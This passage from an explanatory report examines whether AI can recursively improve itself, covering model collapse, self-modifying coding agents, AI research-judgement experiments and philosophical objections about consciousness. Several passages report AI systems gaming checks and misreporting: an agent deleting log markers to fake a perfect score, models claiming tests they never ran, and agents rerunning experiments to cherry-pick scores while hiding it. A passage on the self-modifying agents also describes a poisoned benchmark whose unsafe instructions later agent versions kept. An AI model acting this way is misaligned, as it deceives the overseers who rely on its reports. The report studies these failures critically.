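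These results are for models that nobody had specifically trained to correct themselves. Developers have since trained models to do this, using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Liu and colleagues describe SCoRe, a method that trains a model over several successive attempts so that self-correction becomes a lasting skill, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that improved its reasoning through rewards. So it is no longer true in general that language models can't correct their own reasoning.

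The outside check still exists, but it now happens during training instead of when the model answers. Some systems also no longer need people to supply the problems. In Absolute Zero, one model invents programming tasks and solves them, while a computer runs the code to establish the right answers. Such a system can practise without human examples, but only on tasks where running code can determine the right answer. A higher programming score doesn't show how far the resulting skill at self-correction carries over to other kinds of work.

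### Model collapse

Training on a model's own output has another danger, which doesn't depend on bad judgement. Suppose a bag contains 100 balls, each a different colour. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back, and does this 100 times. They then fill a new bag to match the notes. On average, about 37 of the colours will be missing from it because, by chance, they were never drawn. A lost colour can't return, so repeating the process removes more colours until, after about 200 rounds on average, every ball is the same colour.

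Something similar happens when each AI model learns only from text that the previous one wrote. Rare words, facts and styles disappear first, because a limited sample is likely to miss them. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this "model collapse" and demonstrated it in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new texts, trained the next model on those, and continued for several generations. The later models produced more repetitive text and some strange errors. Given a passage about medieval church towers, a ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

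The experiment is a poor model of what AI companies do, because it replaced the old data in each generation. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of the original data, performance got only slightly worse. Later studies found that collapse can be avoided if each generation's synthetic data are added to the real data. Companies can also check synthetic data before using them, for example by running generated code and discarding whatever fails.

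Zhang and colleagues cite a more pessimistic result from Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that even a very small share of synthetic data can cause collapse. Here, "collapse" means that adding more data stops improving the model. That could slow progress, but it doesn't mean that the model's output degenerates into nonsense. Unchecked synthetic data are therefore a reason to expect waste and lower quality, but much weaker evidence that attempts at self-improvement must make models worse.

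### Zenil's argument for a formal limit

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, tries to turn model collapse into a proof that the singularity is not near. The argument describes each generation of training by a single equation:

P′ = α·P + (1 − α)·Q

P is the true distribution of the data, Q is the distribution of the current model's output, and P′ is the mixture the next model trains on. α (alpha) is the share of the training signal that comes from outside the model, including new human data, results from the environment, and answers that an external check has confirmed.

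If α stays above some fixed positive level and the models can learn any mixture perfectly, Q converges to P. With α at 0.1, 22 generations remove about 90 percent of the initial error. Zenil derives two kinds of decay that occur when α falls towards zero and every model learns from a limited sample. Diversity shrinks, as with the coloured balls, and the model's average output drifts away from the truth because nothing corrects it.

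The equation for the drift also shows how much an outside signal helps. If each generation adds a random error of variance σ² and there is no outside signal, the variance of the total error is 100σ² after 100 generations and keeps growing. If 1 percent of the signal comes from outside, the variance levels off at about 50σ², and with 10 percent it levels off at about 5σ².

Zenil extends the result to groups of models that learn from each other. These groups collapse in the same way, but more slowly. As a remedy, Zenil proposes combining neural networks with programs that search for the mechanism behind the data, because this search might reveal more than imitating the data can.

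The conclusion about the singularity depends on several assumptions, the first being that α goes to zero. Zenil justifies this by noting that believers in the singularity expect AI to need less and less human or external input. But a system can stop needing people without cutting itself off from evidence. An automated laboratory that trains models and measures their performance gets an outside signal from every experiment, even if no person sees the results. Zenil says explicitly that the theorems don't cover systems with a lasting external check, so they don't cover this laboratory.

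They also assume that the error added by each generation doesn't shrink fast enough to keep the total bounded. If every model trained on twice as much data as the last, the variance of the new error would halve each time, and the total variance would never exceed 2σ², even with no outside signal. So a vanishing α isn't sufficient for unlimited drift. The models would learn nothing new about the world from this data, but they wouldn't collapse.

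A further assumption is that training means imitating a distribution, which describes the main phase of training a language model well, but not reinforcement learning. Zenil replies that rewards work for a game such as Go because the rules provide a perfect test of success, which open-ended subjects lack. If the test is itself a trained model, it can decay too, and if it is a simple fixed measure, the system will learn to exploit it.

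The warning about exploitation is serious, but a judge doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. In the earlier example, a judge that accepted a fifth of all wrong answers still raised accuracy from 30 to 66 percent. Its usefulness depends on whether it has information that the model lacks and whether it continues to catch errors as the model changes. Zenil's theorems are good evidence that a model can't improve indefinitely by imitating itself, but they don't establish how well it can improve by testing itself against the world.

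### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Several research groups have built programs that rewrite their own code and keep the versions that do well in tests. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes the best known of these programs, which replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with a process closer to natural selection.

The process starts with a simple coding agent, which is a language model plus code that gives it instructions and tools, such as a file editor. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. It analyses tasks the parent failed and proposes a new feature, and the parent then edits its own code to add it. The system tests the resulting agent on programming tasks. If the new agent can still edit code, it goes into the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent, because its descendants may do better.

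After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks in a subset of SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in published software, up from 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The system had developed better ways to view and edit files, and a procedure for generating several solutions and choosing among them. Progress was slower in a comparison run where the original agent made all the changes to later agents, which is some evidence that the better agents were also better at making improvements.

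But the language model never changed, so all the gains came from using it better. People had also chosen the benchmarks and written the rules for selecting parents and keeping offspring, and these stayed fixed too. Zhang and colleagues describe even the most sophisticated self-modifying systems as tied to outside benchmarks and evaluation criteria that people designed.

One of its experiments shows why an outside check can fail. The language model sometimes produced reports of tests it had not run. The researchers asked the system to reduce these false reports, which they detected by looking for special markers in its logs. One agent achieved a perfect score by removing the markers without improving the behaviour, and only people who read the code could tell.

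A test can also do damage that continues after it is replaced. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted harmful material in a benchmark used by self-modifying coding agents. The agents adopted unsafe instructions and passed them on to later versions, even after the researchers had switched to a clean benchmark. This resembles the accumulation of hidden errors that Yampolskiy worried about in 2015.

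### Newer versions

Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine have mostly changed how the system decides which agents to develop. The agent with the best current score doesn't always have the best descendants, so the Huxley Gödel Machine estimates an agent's potential from how well all its descendants perform. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) introduces a system that compares evidence across tasks and family lines to decide what to modify.

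The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the judges change as well as the agents. This could be useful once agents outgrow a fixed test, but a new judge may just be more lenient. The system therefore checks new judges against known correct answers before they replace old ones, so it still needs some answers that neither the agents nor the judges produced.

These systems are evidence against the claim in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) that every experiment designed to test recursive self-improvement had produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off. The Darwin Gödel Machine had already more than doubled its score over 80 rounds when that article appeared. El Louadi more plausibly notes that people still define what the systems search for and how to measure success. By late 2026 some systems could also rewrite their own search methods, but usually within a fixed outer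 procedure.

### Improving at tasks and improving at improving

A long series of better agents doesn't by itself show that self-improvement compounds, because a fixed procedure could produce all of them. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish the agent from the "improver", their name for whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies the changes. An agent can get better at its tasks while its improver stays the same.

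In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that writes code for the benchmark also edits its own code, so skill at one should help with the other. Hyperagents, a later system, also lets the program that produces new agents rewrite itself. The rewritten program may not be better at producing improved agents. To find out, researchers have to give the old and new versions the same starting agent and the same budget, and see which produces the larger gain.

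Few studies have compared an updated improver with the original. Liu and colleagues report two such comparisons in detail. The first used MetaRSI-v1, a system that can update its model, the surrounding code and its own methods of improvement. In the second round, the updated improver raised the agent's score by 7.2 points, while the original raised it by 4.9. Over five rounds, the total gains were 26.2 points with the updated improver and 20.7 with the original. In this setting, the system got better at improving the agent.

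However, the gains per round shrank with both improvers, even though the better one improved the system more overall. The comparison also left out the effort of updating the improver, which the researchers counted separately, so the better improver's advantage per unit of total effort was smaller than the scores suggest.

The second comparison involved AIDE², in which a fixed outer program rewrites an AI research agent. After this process found a better research agent, the researchers tested whether that agent would also work better as the outer program. They ran the new agent and the original outer program three times each, for 50 steps from the same starting point. The final scores were about 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the original program. Becoming better at research tasks had not made the agent measurably better at improving research agents, though three runs each are too few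 to detect a small effect.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the two results are evidence about particular settings, and that neither proves recursive self-improvement can accelerate indefinitely. Researchers have not yet demonstrated an improver that gets better over many generations by enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work. These experiments mostly modify the code around a model, on budgets far below those of a leading AI company, so they are weak evidence about what happens when a company uses each new model to help train the next.

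## Whether AI can choose and judge research without people

Self-rewriting agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine pursue targets that people have chosen, but researchers at an AI company mostly have to find their own. They decide which problem deserves a month of work, whether a disappointing result came from a bad idea or a bad experiment, and when to give up. If AI can't acquire this judgement, people will have to stay in the self-improvement loop.

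Anthropic illustrates the difference with how it assigns work. A new employee gets a task, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and chooses the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but is still much worse at choosing goals.

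Researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected this order, thinking engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. A year later, people interviewed by Field and colleagues described a middle stage in which AI handles parts of a project while people keep control of the high-level direction. AI was roughly at that stage on November 30, 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute published its *Technical primer*. In some projects, AI systems propose and test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

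### Research with a fixed target

AI does best when someone else has set the goal and a computer can score every attempt. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The rise from threefold to 52-fold on the same test is more informative than the 52-fold figure alone.

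In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents something closer to a research problem, which was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weak model labels the training examples, often wrongly, and the strong model learns from those labels. A method's score is the share it recovers of the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct labels. If those were 60 and 80 percent, a method that brought the strong model to 65 percent would recover a quarter of the gap.

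Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 proposed their own ideas, tested them and shared findings on a forum. They recovered 97 percent within five days, after 800 combined hours of work costing about $18,000.

This comparison favors the agents. The two people were adapting known methods and worked only about 110 hours, assuming eight-hour days. The agents could submit unlimited answers to a server that returned their scores, and some exploited this by repeating a run with different random numbers and keeping the luckiest result. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they adapted the method badly.

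People also supplied the problem, the scoring and some of the direction. Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different line of research to start from. Another nine agents that chose for themselves concentrated on a few ideas, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. In the newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that the "true question" raised by the experiment was when machines will be able to propose research directions effectively themselves, since he saw that as the only meaningful role left to people.

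A follow-up in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, suggests that this role may already be shrinking. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods that would correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and flattery. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

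The human ideas set a fairly low standard. On three of the seven, none of them improved behaviour on every benchmark without damaging the model's general abilities. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

Their other experiment bears more directly on judgement, because it compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so the human starting point gave no measurable benefit, although it had seemed valuable in the earlier study. The agents ran on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and started with a shared survey of the literature, and either could explain the difference from the earlier study. People still chose the benchmarks,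 and that choice mattered because methods optimized for a single benchmark didn't carry over to others. Anthropic adds that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement on a smaller scale, within single working sessions. It collected records from January to March 2026 of its researchers using Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's actual choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

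Anthropic chose moments where the person's decision had room for improvement, so the 64 percent win rate does not show that the model has better judgement than the researchers. On another 127 moments, where the person's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. At those rates, a model would win more than half the time only if more than two-thirds of people's decisions had room for improvement. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge could only estimate their results.

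The test is better evidence of a trend, because the moments were equally favourable to every model and the newer one still did better. The test also suggests that a model could be useful for flagging likely detours while a person remains in charge.

### Research without a fixed target

The least encouraging results for AI come from projects where the agent has to decide for itself what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that researchers can control by editing its weights. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less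 accurate. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did essentially all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for logistics and one software bug. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the papers were poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got 2 and the alarm paper got 1, both clear rejections.

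The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own, but the agents gave them up too easily. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on the alarm tried six approaches, dropped all of them within 14 hours based on small tests, and then argued that no such alarm could exist. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

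Each agent could also send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they had the time and money to start again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They gave similar weight to the fatal flaws and the many trivial ones listed in the reviews, and telling these apart is a large part of what people mean by judgement.

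Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the submissions, and they had their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But the team repeated the alarm project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's software for running agents, and most of the same failures appeared. This time the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, leaving little for testing the best one properly.

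Epoch AI avoided subjective grading by setting a task with a measurable result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent new ways to improve a model after its main training. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human one that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Sol's method, which appeared to copy earlier work, achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after Epoch AI accounted for its slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

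The human method was good enough to be published as a paper, and most people's attempts to invent something comparable would also fail. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so its failure may understate what the underlying model could do.

Both models also overstated their results. When they couldn't make real progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up didn't mention them. This was a failure of honesty more than of judgement, because both models recognized in their transcripts that this would inflate their scores. Either way, a person has to check everything. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did better, giving up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

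Epoch AI then tried newer models, which had probably seen the human method in their training data, but they still couldn't match it. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as well as having them. This is evidence that judgement isn't the only missing ability, although judgement is hard to separate from carrying out ideas. Fable 5.1 started to implement the method but abandoned it after several negative experiments. Since the method works, this was the same kind of mistake the agents had made on the two NeurIPS questions.

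GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method partly reconstructed from the human one, but didn't disclose where the method came from. Owen and Bye attribute the score mostly to memory, so it is weak evidence that Astra could have found the idea itself.

### Whether judgement can be trained

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. Some evidence supports this. Newer models choose better next steps. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent, though Claude judged the results and an employee had chosen each task. In pilot runs for Kirgis and colleagues' study, agents that didn't reason at length before acting produced even worse papers. Despite their results, Owen and Bye say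 that recent models do far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have.

The opposing view is that judgement lacks the quick, checkable feedback that made models good at programming. An agent that speeds up code learns within minutes whether a change worked. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, each attempt took about half an hour of training on one chip. It may take months to learn whether a research direction was worth choosing, and even then a failure could be due to bad luck or poor execution.

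Collecting such feedback would be expensive, but a leading AI company could afford it, so cost alone doesn't rule it out. Training a model on 10,000 projects like those Kirgis and colleagues set would cost $30 million for the model's work, at $3,000 per project, plus the chips for its experiments. If an expert needed two days to grade each paper, grading would take about 80 person-years.

The quality of the grades is a bigger problem. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and roughly half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A model trained on these decisions would partly learn what reviewers happen to like. An AI grader would be cheaper, and Kirgis and colleagues think that a reliable one could drive rapid progress. But their AI reviewers saw only bad papers and rejected them all, so the result doesn't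 show whether they can recognize good ones.

Models could also get feedback from research whose outcome is already known. Anthropic's next-step test shows a judge how a session ended, and the same kind of record could in principle be used for training. So could Epoch AI's method of asking a model to rediscover a result published after its training data ends. Both would reward good decisions without an expert grading each one. They suit decisions whose consequences appear within hours or weeks, and are much less useful for deciding which problems will matter in three years.

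AI will probably acquire research judgement in stages. Choosing the next experiment seems to be a trainable skill, and AI is already getting better at it. There is much less evidence on whether AI can choose whole research directions. Chen and colleagues' agents did well without human directions, but only when people had fixed the measure of success in advance. Wen and colleagues accordingly expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimize without gaming them.

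### Progress while people keep choosing

Anthropic argues that progress could compound even if Claude never acquires good research taste. It reasons that breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Claude now does well.

By Amdahl's law, the work that people still do limits how much AI can speed up research, so gains keep compounding only if the human share of the work keeps shrinking. That share could shrink even if people always chose the main goals, provided each new model needed less supervision to pursue them. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck, and employees working with capable models now generate far more ideas than the company can pursue, which makes choosing among them more important.

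Agents can partly make up for poor judgement by running more experiments, but this worsens any shortage of computing power, especially when experiments have to be large. If one in five experiments chosen by a good researcher succeeds, but only one in fifty chosen by an agent does, the agent needs ten times as many experiments per success. That hardly matters if each takes half an hour on a single chip, as in Chen and colleagues' study. But if each uses thousands of chips for a week, the waste could cancel the benefit of having unlimited artificial researchers.

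Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is improving on well-specified measures. If most of it is improving on such measures, agents that can't write a good conference paper might still automate most of what makes models better. Epoch AI has begun to break the question down by listing more than sixty tasks that go into AI research and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

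## The argument that self-awareness is required

People who doubt the singularity often say that a machine can't really improve itself because it isn't aware of having a self, but fewer defend the claim in detail. The most direct published defence is probably *Can Computers Become Conscious, an Essential Condition for the Singularity?* by the physicist Robert Logan (2017). Logan argues at length that computers can't be conscious, but assumes that consciousness is "an essential ingredient" of the singularity. Logan connects consciousness to ability mainly by remarking that emotions help people reason. Logan also uses "singularity" to mean machines surpassing human intelligence at all, so the argument, if it worked, would rule out any such machine, not only runaway self-improvement.

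A shorter version appears in Michael Shermer's *In the Year 9595* (*Scientific American*, 2012). After IBM's computer Watson beat the best players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, liked to ask whether it knew that it had won. Watson's designer, David Ferrucci, said that it did: "Because I told it that it won." Shermer thought AI was centuries away from matching people, partly because nobody knows how brains produce conscious thoughts, let alone how to program a machine to have them.

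Critics more often cite AI's supposed lack of consciousness to argue that it can't be dangerous. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists "AI Can't be Conscious" and "Self-Improvement is Impossible" as separate objections, and replies to the first that the risk doesn't depend on whether AI has experiences.

### What "self-awareness" could mean

Watson had a little self-knowledge, since it had the information that it had won, but it presumably had no phenomenal consciousness and felt no triumph. "Self-awareness" can also mean a sense of oneself as an agent with wants, which a system has if it acts on aims of its own.

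Engineers usually use "self-awareness" to mean self-knowledge, sometimes with goals included. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes a design for AI agents and defines "self-aware" by testable functions, such as estimating one's own abilities and telling knowledge from assumption. It adds that these functions don't show that an agent has subjective experience.

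The objection can be reconstructed like this:

1. Open-ended self-improvement requires self-awareness.
2. AI lacks self-awareness and always will.
3. So AI can't improve itself without limit.

Step 2 needs the words "always will", because otherwise the limit might disappear with the next model. "Self-awareness" must also mean the same thing in both steps, but much of the argument's appeal seems to come from switching between two meanings. Step 1 sounds right if the term means self-knowledge, since it is hard to repair something one knows nothing about, while step 2 sounds right if it means consciousness.

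A separate, more technical literature covers self-knowledge. For example, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that recursive self-improvement depends on a formal capacity for self-reference. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) offers a proof that perfect self-awareness is impossible, which would apply to people too. If self-awareness instead means consciousness or having wants, the hard part of the argument is step 1.

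### Penrose on mathematical insight

The physicist Roger Penrose gives the best reason to think that consciousness matters for ability. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argues that mathematicians have a conscious understanding that no computation could reproduce. The philosopher John Lucas made a similar argument in 1961. Both start from what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* calls the "Gödel sentence", a mathematical statement that amounts to the claim that it can't itself be proved within a given formal system. If the system proved the statement, it would have proved something false. So if the system is consistent, it can't prove the statement, and the statement is therefore true.

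In its simplest form, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose some program, F, can establish exactly the mathematics that a human mathematician can.
2. If F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but F can't prove it.
3. The mathematician can see that the sentence is true.
4. So the mathematician can establish something that F can't, which contradicts the first step.

Penrose concludes that understanding isn't computation, and looks for its source in quantum effects in the brain.

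The third step is the weak point. The mathematician can see only that the sentence is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that too. To know that the sentence is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent. But F would be a program about as complicated as a human brain, so nobody could check its consistency by looking at it, and people contradict themselves often enough to make it doubtful.

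Chalmers (1995) finds a second argument by Penrose more interesting in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. Suppose I learn that I am the formal system F. I trust my own reasoning, so I can infer that F is sound, and from this I can prove a statement that F can't. Chalmers attributes the problem to the assumption that I can know my own reasoning to be sound. That assumption leads to contradictions by itself, whether or not I am a computer. Löb's theorem creates much the same problem for a machine trying to approve its successor.

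Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* adds that mathematicians must arrive at their intuitions by some physical process. A computer might be able to carry out that process even if the steps look nothing like a formal proof of what they intuit. Wrigley, in *Gödel and the nature of the mind*, also denies that Gödel's theorems show the mind to be non-computational.

In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude, guided by the mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This is strong evidence against the premise that this level of mathematical ability needs something non-computable, but it is not evidence about whether Claude is conscious. Penrose could still be right about some Gödel sentences, but AI researchers improve training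 methods by running experiments, not by recognizing Gödel sentences. If Penrose were right about the physics, the limit would apply to computers, but perhaps not to a machine built to use the same quantum effects.

### Turing's replies

Alan Turing addressed an earlier version of Shermer's question. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and "not only write it but know that it had written it". Turing (1950) replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that this standard, taken strictly, would make it impossible to know that anyone else thinks, since the only way to be sure would be to be that machine or person. In practice, people follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing suggested questioning the machine about its sonnet, as an examiner would, and expected most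 critics to accept good answers over a sustained conversation.

This doesn't show that such a machine would be conscious. Turing admitted that consciousness is mysterious, but he argued that we can find out what machines can do without solving that mystery first. That is enough for the question of self-improvement, because an intelligence explosion would be a rapid increase in what machines can do.

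Turing also answered the claim that a machine can't be the subject of its own thought. When a machine solves the equation x² − 40x − 11 = 0, the equation is its subject matter in an ordinary sense, and a machine can be its own subject matter in the same sense. It can help write its own programs, predict the effect of changes to its own structure, and modify its programs after observing the results of its behaviour. Turing called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". His timing was optimistic by several decades, but the Darwin Gödel Machine does roughly this. All of these abilities require information about the machine, but none obviously requires conscious experience.

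### Whether better design needs consciousness

Natural selection isn't aware of anything, yet it produced the human brain, which designs things far better than any brain before it. A defender of the objection could fairly reply that this took hundreds of millions of years and that a runaway would need a faster method. But much of the slowness came from random mutations and long generations. The Darwin Gödel Machine is much faster because a language model proposes the changes and a test takes minutes or hours, and its designers didn't have to settle whether the model was conscious.

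Consciousness also isn't sufficient for self-improvement. A brain surgeon is conscious and knows a lot about brains, but can't work out by reflection how to make one cleverer. Yampolskiy made a similar point in response to Walsh, saying that people already have access to their own source code, DNA, and still don't understand how it produces intelligence. Machines could have the same problem, since nobody knows how clever a system must be to understand itself. AI companies mostly avoid the problem by changing a model and measuring what happens.

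Consciousness might still do something useful in people. A driver on a familiar road can think about other things, but a strange noise from the engine usually requires conscious attention. Research is full of unexpected problems too. Suppose consciousness does help people deal with the unexpected. If a computer can do this without being conscious, then self-improvement doesn't require consciousness. If doing it requires consciousness, then any computer that learned to do it would be conscious, and step 2 would be false. The objection holds only if computers can't do it at all. Penrose tried to prove something like this, but most others who raise the objection have no such argument.

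### Machines without motives

Self-improvement may seem to depend more on having wants than on being conscious. The best-known argument that computers have no wants is in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in notes in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to produce replies. The people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but the person in the room understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for a machine to understand anything or have beliefs and desires. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, he allows that people might one day build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or other materials, so the argument doesn't establish that machines must always lack a mind.

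In 2014 Searle reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and wrote that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Hibbard (2014) quotes this passage in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* and replies that AI is dangerous because of its behaviour, regardless of what is going on inside. Searle conceded that if a computer can fly planes, drive cars and win at chess, its lack of consciousness doesn't matter for many purposes, but he held that real malice requires consciousness. Finding a better training algorithm seems to be a task like flying planes, where the lack of consciousness doesn't matter. Chalmers (2010), quoted in the online discussion *Searle vs Bostrom*, wrote more generally that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent.

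Another of Searle's arguments bears more directly on improvement. As COVE's *John R. Searle, "What Your Computer Can't Know" (2014)* summarizes it, a computer can add 2 and 2 and print 4, but the output means nothing until a person interprets it. One could extend this to improvement, since a change is an improvement only by some standard, and standards come from people. But once people have set the standard, whether a change meets it no longer depends on anyone's interpretation. For example, if an AI rewrites a program to finish in half the time, the program will run faster whether or not anyone is watching.

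A popular version of the objection appears in The Beautiful Prison's *The Metacognition Problem*, an anonymous web essay written with the help of an AI model. It argues that real improvement "requires a subject who cares". Caring determines what a human researcher counts as better and keeps the researcher working. An AI company can do both for a model by giving it a target and leaving it running. A program can follow an instruction to make its successor better at research without wanting anything, and each successor can get the same instruction. Choosing a worthwhile target is harder, and AI isn't yet good at it. But the evidence on research judgement suggests that AI lacks a skill, and it is unclear why adding a desire would supply that skill.

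The writer Erik Larson, interviewed in Mind Matters News' *The Singularity — When We Merge With AI — Won't Happen*, accuses believers in the singularity of assuming that a machine becomes alive once it is smart enough. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, but it has no feelings about how people treat it. The criticism is reasonable when applied to films, but Good's argument has no step in which the machine comes alive.

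### Landgrebe and Smith

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the most sweeping case for step 2. They deny that a machine will ever have human-like intelligence, let alone a will. Without appealing to anything non-physical, they argue that computers can only run mathematical models and that mathematics can't adequately model a human being. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* first appeared in 2022, and they defend it in light of the progress made since in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026).

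Landgrebe and Smith distinguish systems that equations can capture, such as the solar system or a toaster, from "complex systems", such as the weather, a stock market or a person. Complex systems keep producing new elements and new patterns of interaction, and their behaviour depends on surroundings that also change. Many are non-ergodic, which means roughly that you can't use the average over many cases to predict what will happen in one case over time. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from economics. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across all players grows 5 percent a round, but a typical player loses about 5 percent. If each player starts with $100, after a hundred rounds the average is about $13,000, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

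An AI model learns from a sample of past data. Its good results are guaranteed to continue only if new data come from the same source, and according to Landgrebe and Smith, human life never stays the same for long. They also think mathematics can't describe the will. In *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, they add that a will couldn't evolve in machines by itself either, because nobody can reproduce the conditions under which biological intelligence evolved.

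The blog post *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity* replies that people often build things they can't model, such as the internet and the global economy. A commenter objects that this misses the point, because Landgrebe and Smith claim that no data could represent human intelligence, however well people understood it. The commenter offers a stronger reply, that a rough approximation of human intelligence might be enough to help create something better, which could help create something better still.

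The self-improvement loop needs skill at AI research, not a copy of a person. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems can work well, and they describe language models as very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully. Under their narrow definition of intelligence, an intelligent act must be sudden, new to the organism and not the product of trial and error. By that definition, an AI could find a better training method after 150 scored attempts without having acted intelligently.

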